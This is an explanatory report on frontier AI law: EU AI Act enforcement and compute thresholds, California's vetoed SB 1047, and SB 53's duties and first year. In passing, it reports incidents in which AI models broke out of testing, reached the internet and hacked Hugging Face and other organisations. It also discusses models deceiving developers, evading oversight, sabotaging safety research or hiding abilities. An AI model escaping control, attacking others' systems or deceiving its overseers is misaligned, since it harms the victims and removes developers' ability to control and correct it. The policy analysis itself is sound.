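The Commission sent its safety questions after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and tests in which one of Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for the providers to get their advanced models under control. He called the Act "fully enforced" and said a recall was possible in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). "Fully enforced" was an overstatement,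 because older models still had almost a year to comply and the Commission had so far sent only questions.

By mid-October the AI Office had judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient and had asked both companies specifically about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Uuk reports that in November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as OpenAI had said of Astra.

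According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was preparing in early December for formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. It had not fined either company or opened proceedings against them.

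It is unclear whether the AI Office can check the answers. The unit with the new powers had 36 staff shortly before they took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is about one for each provider that received a request in August. In an open letter in November, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results, Uuk reports. Their concern is especially valid for the threshold, because a provider calculates its own training compute and an outsider has no easy way to notice if it puts the total just below 10^25.

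### Models used only inside the company

The possible investigations may depend on whether the Act covers models that a company has not released. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident gave the "broadest confirmed role" to a research model that OpenAI used only internally, as Andrš notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026). Legal experts doubted in October that the Act covered such models, because the incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

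Andrš argues that companies cannot assume a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. The Act's preamble, which is not binding by itself but which courts use to interpret the law, offers support for this view. It excludes models used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect the rights of people in the EU. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A model that does much of the work of developing the next commercial model could fail the first condition, and a model that breaks into other organisations' systems could fail the second.

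The case is easier when a company sells the model. The Commission's guidelines say a model's life begins with its main training run, so the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk covers development as well as release. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, according to Stan. The Commission could argue that an escape during testing showed that a commercial model's risks had been poorly assessed, and people familiar with its plans described roughly this approach to Bloomberg. If the company never sells the model or builds it into a product, the wording of the exemption is a serious obstacle, and probably only the EU's courts can settle the question.

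OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, according to a Euractiv report published before the outlet's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. OpenAI's notification is not an admission that the Act required it to report the breach, since a company might report an incident simply to avoid an argument about whether it had to.

A gap here would be large, because the most capable models exist inside companies for weeks or months before anyone else can use them. Both the Astra decision and Anthropic's threshold for AI research concern what models can do during that time. The EU could regulate a model's release fairly closely but have little control over the model during its most dangerous period.

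### The dispute over updating 10^25

EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2023, when very few models exceeded it. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 tens of models were about to exceed it, and that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, or six if they extend the period. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold in this way when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

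The Act gives two examples of relevant changes, better algorithms and more efficient hardware. More efficient hardware makes computing cheaper, so more companies can pass 10^25 floating-point operations with models that are nowhere near the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let a company reach a given level of ability with less compute, and a dangerous model may therefore stay below the threshold.

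Whether to raise the threshold depends on what the upper tier is for. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Under that definition, the threshold has to rise as those models improve, or the tier will fill up with ordinary models. Raising it would also give a small regulator more time for the few models that matter most. But if the tier is meant to catch models above some fixed level of danger, raising the threshold just because many models have passed it would be a mistake, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid does not become safer when a better one is released.

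The Commission could keep the current compute threshold and correct individual cases, by accepting rebuttals from providers whose models have fallen behind and designating capable models below the threshold. This is more precise than moving the threshold but takes far more work per model. It also makes the law less predictable, because companies can calculate their training compute but can only guess how the Commission will compare their models with others.

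In February 2026 the Commission listed a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year but postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has proposed other measures. In April the Commission had still not committed to an update. The threshold remains 10^25 FLOP in Holistic AI's copy of Article 51, checked against the EU's official consolidated text. Raising it to 10^26 would match the compute threshold in the US state laws and move the model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP out of the upper tier, unless the Commission designated it. Its provider would still need the documentation, the copyright policy and the training-data summary.

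## California's SB 1047: the vetoed bill and the dispute over model size

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that in some respects went further than the EU's AI Act. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and withhold any model that was too dangerous. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill a month later, largely because it used the size of a model to decide whom to regulate. The European Commission can correct the AI Act's threshold in individual cases, but SB 1047 gave no official that power, so the choice of threshold mattered much more.

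### A threshold of compute and cost

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covers a new model only if its training takes more than 10^26 operations and that compute costs more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training starts. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model is also covered if the fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million. The most advanced models of June 2024 had used about a tenth of 10^26 operations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), so the bill was about future models.

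The version of SB 1047 that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed in April covered any model above 10^26 operations and any other model likely to do about as well on common benchmarks. After critics said this would burden startups, Wiener dropped the benchmark clause and added the $100 million condition. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said at a public event, according to Transformer's *Wiener*. The dollar figure made that promise easy to check, since a company that can't spend $100 million on compute for one model is exempt however cheap chips become.

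But the change also meant that the bill would cover less over time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, explains why in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. Because a model has to meet both conditions, the real threshold is whichever is higher:

10^26 operations, or $100 million ÷ the price of one operation

Mowshowitz cites a rough estimate by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million. At that price, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and if the price halves, it buys 2.9 × 10^26. Better algorithms would also make models below the threshold more capable. Mowshowitz expected little practical harm from this, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million per model.

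A state agency could have updated both compute figures every year from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figures, except for inflation adjustments. The agency could therefore have raised the threshold without limit, but could not have lowered it below the amount of computing power that $100 million would buy.

The $10 million condition for fine-tuning would have made no difference at first, since 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $21 million at Clark's price. It was there to guarantee that smaller fine-tuning projects would never create duties. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, points out in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could change the condition.

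### What a covered developer would have owed

| When | Duty |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse; be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls; write a safety and security protocol and publish it |
| Before use or release | Assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm"; keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests; put safeguards in place |
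| Every year | Review the protocol; from 2026, hire an independent auditor and publish the audit report; send the state's attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive |
| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Developers could redact the published documents to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information, but the attorney general could request the full versions.

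The bill's transparency duties were to publish the protocol and the audit, report incidents and certify compliance. The rest of the bill regulated what developers did. It banned the release of any covered model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, even if the developer disclosed the risk. It also banned using such a model internally, except to train or evaluate it or to comply with the law. For example, a company could not have used such a model to write its software. The EU's Act is unclear on this point.

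The bill also made developers liable if they failed to take reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence cases. A court could consider how good a developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with similar companies' protocols. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. These penalties applied only if a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred.

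Under the bill, developers would not have needed the state's permission to train or release a model. Wiener said he had rejected proposals for a licence. The release ban resembled the promise companies made in Seoul that May, but courts rather than companies would have ultimately decided how much risk was acceptable.

### The case for the bill

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024). They argued that severe risks could emerge within years, and that companies with "massive incentives" to cut corners could not be left to regulate themselves. They considered the bill mild because companies would assess their own risks and not be strictly liable for a catastrophe. They did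 not expect developers to leave California, because the bill applied to any developer doing business there, wherever it was based.

When critics dismissed the risks as science fiction, Bengio and colleagues replied that companies should then have no problem being accountable for them. This answers the objection to liability well, because liability costs a company little if the harm never happens. It is a weaker defense of audits and annual reviews, which a company has to pay for even if its models turn out to be harmless.

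Anthropic (2024) was more hesitant, writing to Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that it was not certain. It said that some companies had no safety framework, others had vague ones, and nothing prevented any of them from misleading the public about their tests. The bill would require every large developer to adopt a framework and be honest about it, but would let each developer decide what the framework contained.

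Anthropic also thought disclosure alone would be too weak, because a company could openly publish very poor safety practices and face only public disapproval. Liability, it argued, would give companies a stronger reason to adopt practices that work, without the state having to prescribe them while best practice was still changing. Anthropic still worried that ambiguous audit rules or early court orders could lead to detailed state control, and that 72 hours was too short a deadline for incident reports.

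### The case against it

OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. It said that expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons sits mostly in federal agencies, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them too thin. It also said that differing state laws would slow companies down. OpenAI cited the Bletchley Declaration, among other agreements, as evidence that the federal government was already acting, but the Declaration places no duties on companies. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory but doubted that Congress would act in time.

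Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected to the bill in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She wrote that no standard tests could establish with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, and that the bill relied on guidance nobody had written yet. She had a point, since OpenAI and Anthropic still relied heavily on judgement in 2026 to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. But poor tests also make it harder to trust a company that says its model is safe. Her other complaint was that the bill neglected present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes, which is more an argument for additional laws than against this one.

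The objection about open models was harder to answer. Lofgren feared that companies would stop publishing their models if they were liable for what others did with them. The Assembly committee had noticed the same difficulty. Under the bill, responsibility for a covered model passed from its original developer to someone who fine-tuned it only once the fine-tuning had used 3 × 10^25 operations. Yet according to OpenAI's guidance, a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all fine-tuning below the threshold.

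Amendments in August softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care and limited developers' responsibility to harms that their model had caused or materially enabled. Developers would still have had to consider that they could not recall a published model. For the most dangerous models, reasonable care might have meant not publishing them, which supporters could regard as the law's purpose and opponents as its main drawback.

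The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the threshold "arbitrary and shifting". It wrote that the bill would soon cover many startups, because many had raised well over $100 million and the compute used to train AI models was growing about fourfold each year. It compared the threshold to the 1990s export controls on "supercomputers", which would apply to today's smartphones. The comparison suits a threshold based only on compute, but under SB 1047 cheaper hardware alone could never bring a model into scope, because the $100 million condition would still exempt it. That condition also applied to what a company spent on compute for one model, not to what it had raised from investors.

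The firm had better grounds for its concerns about the risk of criminal charges for false certifications and the broad powers of a planned Frontier Model Division. The August amendments removed both and added the $10 million condition for fine-tuning.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) accepted much of the supporters' case. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that rules for the state alone "may well be warranted". But he thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous".

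Governor Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide to danger. The Assembly committee had conceded in June that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a critical harm, while one trained with 10^26 might prove harmless. The $100 million condition made the problem worse, because the state agency could not have extended the law to a model it found to be dangerous if that model had cost less to train.

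If small models can also be dangerous, the obvious remedy is to add a second test that covers them, not to leave the largest models unregulated. The April version of the bill had such a test, the benchmark clause, but Wiener removed it under pressure to protect smaller developers. Newsom's veto left both large and small models without these duties. Legal Dive reported that Wiener responded that the companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

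Defenders of thresholds answer that compute is only a first filter, but it can be applied before training, when there is still time to secure the model and plan tests. They add that the most expensive models are also the most likely to have abilities that no earlier model had. By the time a cheaper model catches up, developers and governments will have seen those abilities in a larger one and had time to prepare. Mowshowitz used this argument when he played down the effect of the cost condition. He wrote that anyone training with only $100 million of compute in 2026 would be following someone who had already trained something bigger.

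This seems a fair description, but a warning is useful only if someone can act on it. If a small developer publishes a model with a dangerous ability a year after frontier models gained it, duties on the largest companies do not stop people from misusing the small developer's model.

SB 1047 also tied only some of a developer's obligations to the risks it found. Ari Kagan, who worked for another of the bill's sponsors, said that obligations would be proportional to those risks, which was true of the safeguards and the release ban. But the protocol, the audits and the annual statements applied to every covered model, however harmless it proved. An earlier draft had exempted models that developers could show lacked dangerous capabilities. The Assembly committee removed the exemption, partly because developers had to claim it before training, when there was no model to test.

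Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people use a model and would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it made important decisions or handled sensitive data. Rules based on use make sense for hiring or lending, where a regulator can find the company using the model, but they offer little protection against someone who uses a general-purpose model to plan an attack. Building weapons for such an attack is already illegal, as Kagan noted, but that would not stop a terrorist organisation.

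### The California Report on thresholds

Newsom asked three academics to advise on what should come next. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom Fortune (2024) described as a vocal opponent of SB 1047. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) appeared in June 2025. It takes no position on any particular bill but examines the choice of threshold much more carefully than the veto message does.

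Bommasani and colleagues distinguish four types of threshold, according to what they measure:

| Type | Example | When the value is known | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Number of employees | Before training | Misses small companies with powerful models; catches large firms that are only experimenting with AI |
| Cost | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Predicts risk poorly; gains in efficiency soon make the figure outdated |
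| Model | Score on a test of hacking ability | After training | Experts do not agree on which tests to trust |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release | Developers may not know it, especially for open models |

They advise governments to start from the purpose of the rule. A law meant to spare startups could base its threshold on headcount or revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse should base it on dangerous capabilities. Governments should then consider how early anyone can determine a metric's value, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Timing limits which duties a law can impose, because a state can't expect a developer to follow special rules during training if the developer learns only after release that the rules apply.

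Without verification, companies may decide for themselves that a law does not cover them. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI law in New York under which companies made this decision themselves and very few did anything to comply. Outsiders with access to a model can repeat a capability test, but checking training compute may require monitoring data centres.

No type does well on all three criteria, and the authors warn against relying on a single measure. They are sceptical of general measures of company size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model. They say training compute "should not be used alone" and works best, if at all, as an easy-to-apply initial filter for deciding which developers need a closer look. They find capability tests and measures of impact promising but not yet practical enough. They also want governments to be able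 to replace the measure itself, whereas SB 1047 would have let the state update only the compute figures.

The authors share Newsom's doubts about compute as a measure of danger. But they partly agree with his critics, and would keep it for the purpose that defenders of thresholds intended.

The report's broader principle is "trust but verify". Because developers know the most about their models, governments should require them to publish information about safety and testing, and outsiders should have ways to check it. The report recommends third-party evaluations, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It supports the case for outside checks with the history of the tobacco and oil industries, in which companies misrepresented what they knew about the harm from their products, though it does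 not accuse AI companies of the same motives.

None of the report's eight principles calls for banning the release of dangerous models or requiring developers to be able to shut them down. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also moved away from such requirements. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one draft required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down.

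## California's SB 53: duties set by training compute and revenue

Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect in January 2026. The new law, also by Scott Wiener, drops the earlier bill's release ban, audits and shutdown requirement. It mostly requires developers to disclose how they handle severe risks, and it makes the largest developers follow the safety plans they publish. The think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it as the first state law designed to address potentially catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

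### Who is in each tier

The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose model. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) or other material modification. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

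7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

Neither stage passes the threshold alone, but the finished model does.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The law can therefore apply before training ends. The definition refers to compute that the developer itself has used or intends to use, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably does not qualify.

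A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it, so a small AI subsidiary of a very large company is in the upper tier. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so a startup that has raised billions of dollars but has few sales is in the lower tier. If the startup's revenue first passes $500 million in 2026, it moves to the upper tier in January 2027.

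### What each tier owes

SB 53 also applies to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, though people often describe it as a law for large companies only. "Any frontier model developer" must report incidents, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis, and developers below the threshold have several other duties too. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), mistakenly lists incident reporting among the duties of large developers. Only large frontier developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments, but *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), mistakenly says that every frontier developer must.

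| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency report with each new model | Website, a way to contact the developer, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | The same, plus summaries of risk assessments and their results, the role of outside evaluators, and other steps taken under its safety framework |
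| Incident reports | To the state within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The same |
| Truthful statements | About catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it | Also about whether it follows its safety framework |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation or gagging clauses; notice to staff of their rights | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
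| Safety framework | None | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | None | Summaries to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |

The transparency report required of lower-tier developers is closer to a product description than a safety document. A developer could complete it truthfully without testing for dangerous capabilities. But lower-tier developers must also report serious incidents, and any public claims they make about catastrophic risk must be true.

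Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

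Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they set capability thresholds, what safeguards follow from them, how they use outside evaluators, how they protect unreleased models from theft, and who inside the company makes sure all this happens. The companies had promised much of this in Seoul, but a large developer now breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. It can still weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

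SB 53 is clearer than the EU's AI Act about models that a company has not released. Large developers' frameworks must cover the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the summaries stay confidential. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

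**Reportable incidents.** A "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

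The first and third definitions are narrow because legislators limited them to actual harm late in the process. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to report the theft of a model within five days. Under California's first definition, a developer does not have to report a theft until somebody is hurt, by which time the state can do much less about it.

SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. An employee who sues over retaliation only has to show that the report probably contributed to it. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

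Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections before the bill passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, argues that the late amendments left too few people eligible. The gap is real but smaller than the title suggests, because other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. An engineer outside the safety team has less protection if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

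### Redaction, penalties and the yearly review

Frontier developers may redact published documents without prior approval to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the redaction's purpose allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general request the unredacted documents, whereas SB 53 only ensures they still exist if an investigator asks for them.

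Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and depends on how serious the violation is. Legislators had earlier proposed a maximum of $10 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's sales, while the EU could fine the same company up to €15 million. The statute does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach might cost $1 million or several million.

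SB 53's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so the revenue threshold determines which frontier developers can be fined as well as which have additional duties. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The attorney general might be able to act under other laws, which SB 53 leaves intact, and employees can still sue over retaliation.

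By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider how early a company can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The California Report proposed the same three criteria. The department should also adopt a federal definition where one exists and suits the law's purpose.

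Only the legislature can change the thresholds. Earlier drafts let the attorney general rewrite the definitions, according to FPF. Unlike the European Commission, state officials cannot extend the rules to individual models below the compute threshold, so a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would not be covered unless the legislature passed a new law.

### The first year in force

By the time SB 53 took effect, the leading companies were already publishing most of what it requires. The legislature acknowledged this in the law's findings, but added that some developers reported too little or inconsistently. OpenAI, for example, already had a safety framework and issued a "system card" with each major model, which developers can use as the transparency report the law requires. For such companies, the law changed the consequences of breaking a promise more than the amount of information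 they published.

The first alleged breach concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect. It was OpenAI's first model to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides.

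OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the report released with the model. OpenAI had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and staff judgement. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

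The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. If it sued, good faith might not protect OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant. It might also have to decide whether OpenAI's clarification changed the framework, because OpenAI would have had to publish and justify any change.

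The hacking of Hugging Face that summer was a more serious test. OpenAI notified the EU of the incident, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage can normally qualify only under the fourth definition, which covers models that deceive their developers. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year was reportable, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026).

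The public cannot look up how many incidents developers have reported. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to produce anonymised summaries until 2027. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, people have learned of recent incidents only through independent research and voluntary disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. Companies disclosed dozens of incidents in which they lost control of a model, so the lack of public information from California's reporting system does not mean that little went wrong.

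Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that he sued the company in November, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack. The state could sue over the incident even though SB 53 did not entitle it to an incident report.

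By then, OpenAI had gone from opposing SB 53 to asking California in August to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

### Scope, detail and triage

Much of the law's effect depends on how the state implements it. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published a guide to implementation, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). Some of its writers and advisers have since moved to the Office of Emergency Services, Anthropic and OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a response to a dilemma. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting leaves people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure gives officials evidence for better rules later. The guide also identifies early choices that are likely to matter for years, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed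 frameworks should be, and how to triage information about incidents.

State officials can only recommend changes to which developers the law covers, because the thresholds are in the statute. Wiener now thinks that more companies should have to write safety plans and report incidents, which Bauer-Kahan proposed in December 2026 in AB 1. Covering more companies would give the state evidence about models behind the frontier, but it would also impose costs on some of the smaller developers that the legislature had wanted to spare.

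The level of detail in frameworks is harder to settle. The statute lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for any of them. A large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so precise promises carry more legal risk than vague ones. Company lawyers probably learned this from the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The state could encourage precision by publishing what it expects under each topic, so that vague frameworks would look inadequate next to precise ones. But if the state prescribed too much, it would lock in today's testing methods while the science is still changing.

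California's Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers and may review those from the public. It can pass them to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. The law does not require an investigation. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws also do not specify what evidence developers must keep after an incident. Without logs of what the model did, an investigator may have little evidence beyond the company's account.

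GovAI recommends requiring developers to preserve specified data and report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses. AB 1 would also broaden reporting by lowering the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and by requiring companies to disclose incidents like the Hugging Face hack. The Office would then receive many more reports, so triage would become more important. The extra work seems worthwhile, given that under the current definitions the state had no right to a report on the best-known AI incident of the year.

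### Whether disclosure is enough without verification

Critics object that SB 53 relies on companies' own reports. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it could comply by writing that it does not use them. It also chooses which tests to run and what to redact. ARI argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". It notes that several companies have warned that their newest models could help people create biological threats, though publishing such warnings does not make the models safer.

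Defenders respond that regulation should begin with transparency. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. SB 53 also gives companies reasons to be honest, because it bans lying about catastrophic risk, lets employees on safety teams report lies to the attorney general, and lets an investigator ask for the unredacted documents. Outsiders can also check compliance. The Midas Project found the alleged breach by comparing OpenAI's published framework with what the company had disclosed about its model.

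That case also shows the limits of outside checks. The Midas Project could complain because OpenAI had announced that the model was High risk. It could not test whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it had no right to sue. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's standard as very low, since a company must only adopt a safety plan of its choice and not violate it or lie about it.

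An accurate public report can also mislead by leaving out information. The evaluation group METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that were missing from the company's published risk report. SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to show METR anything.

The critics are right that SB 53 lacks verification. This is a reason to add verification while keeping disclosure, because an auditor needs a written framework to audit against. Ziosi and colleagues largely agree. They call the law a first step and want California to build its capacity to evaluate models.

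In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 to certify independent organisations that review AI models for safety and to regulate AI auditors, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Illinois goes further by requiring the largest developers to undergo a yearly audit.

In November California's government proposed independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended that the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards, and that officials be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI without human input. These proposals would bring back much of what Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047 and add powers that the bill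 lacked. He maintains that the veto was right at the time.

### Whether developers will stay just below the thresholds

A sharp threshold can also distort what companies do. Take the earlier example of a model with 200 billion parameters:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.2 × 10^13 tokens) = 9.84 × 10^25 FLOP

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8.4 × 10^13 tokens) = 1.008 × 10^26 FLOP

The second model was trained on about 2 percent more text and would be almost indistinguishable from the first, yet only the second counts as a frontier model. A developer close to the threshold could stop training slightly early, or improve the model in ways that the statute does not clearly count, such as using another model to generate better training data. The EU's guidelines count some of the compute used to generate such data, but SB 53 does not mention it. A developer also does not have to notify California that it has crossed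 the threshold, so the attorney general might not find out if it miscounted.

The legislature says it set the thresholds this high to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The law's findings acknowledge that these companies' models may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that new legislation may then be necessary. The yearly review is meant to identify when that happens. It addresses outdated thresholds, but not developers who deliberately stay below them. If the legislature lowered the compute threshold to 5 × 10^25 operations, a developer could train a model with 4.9 × 10^25.

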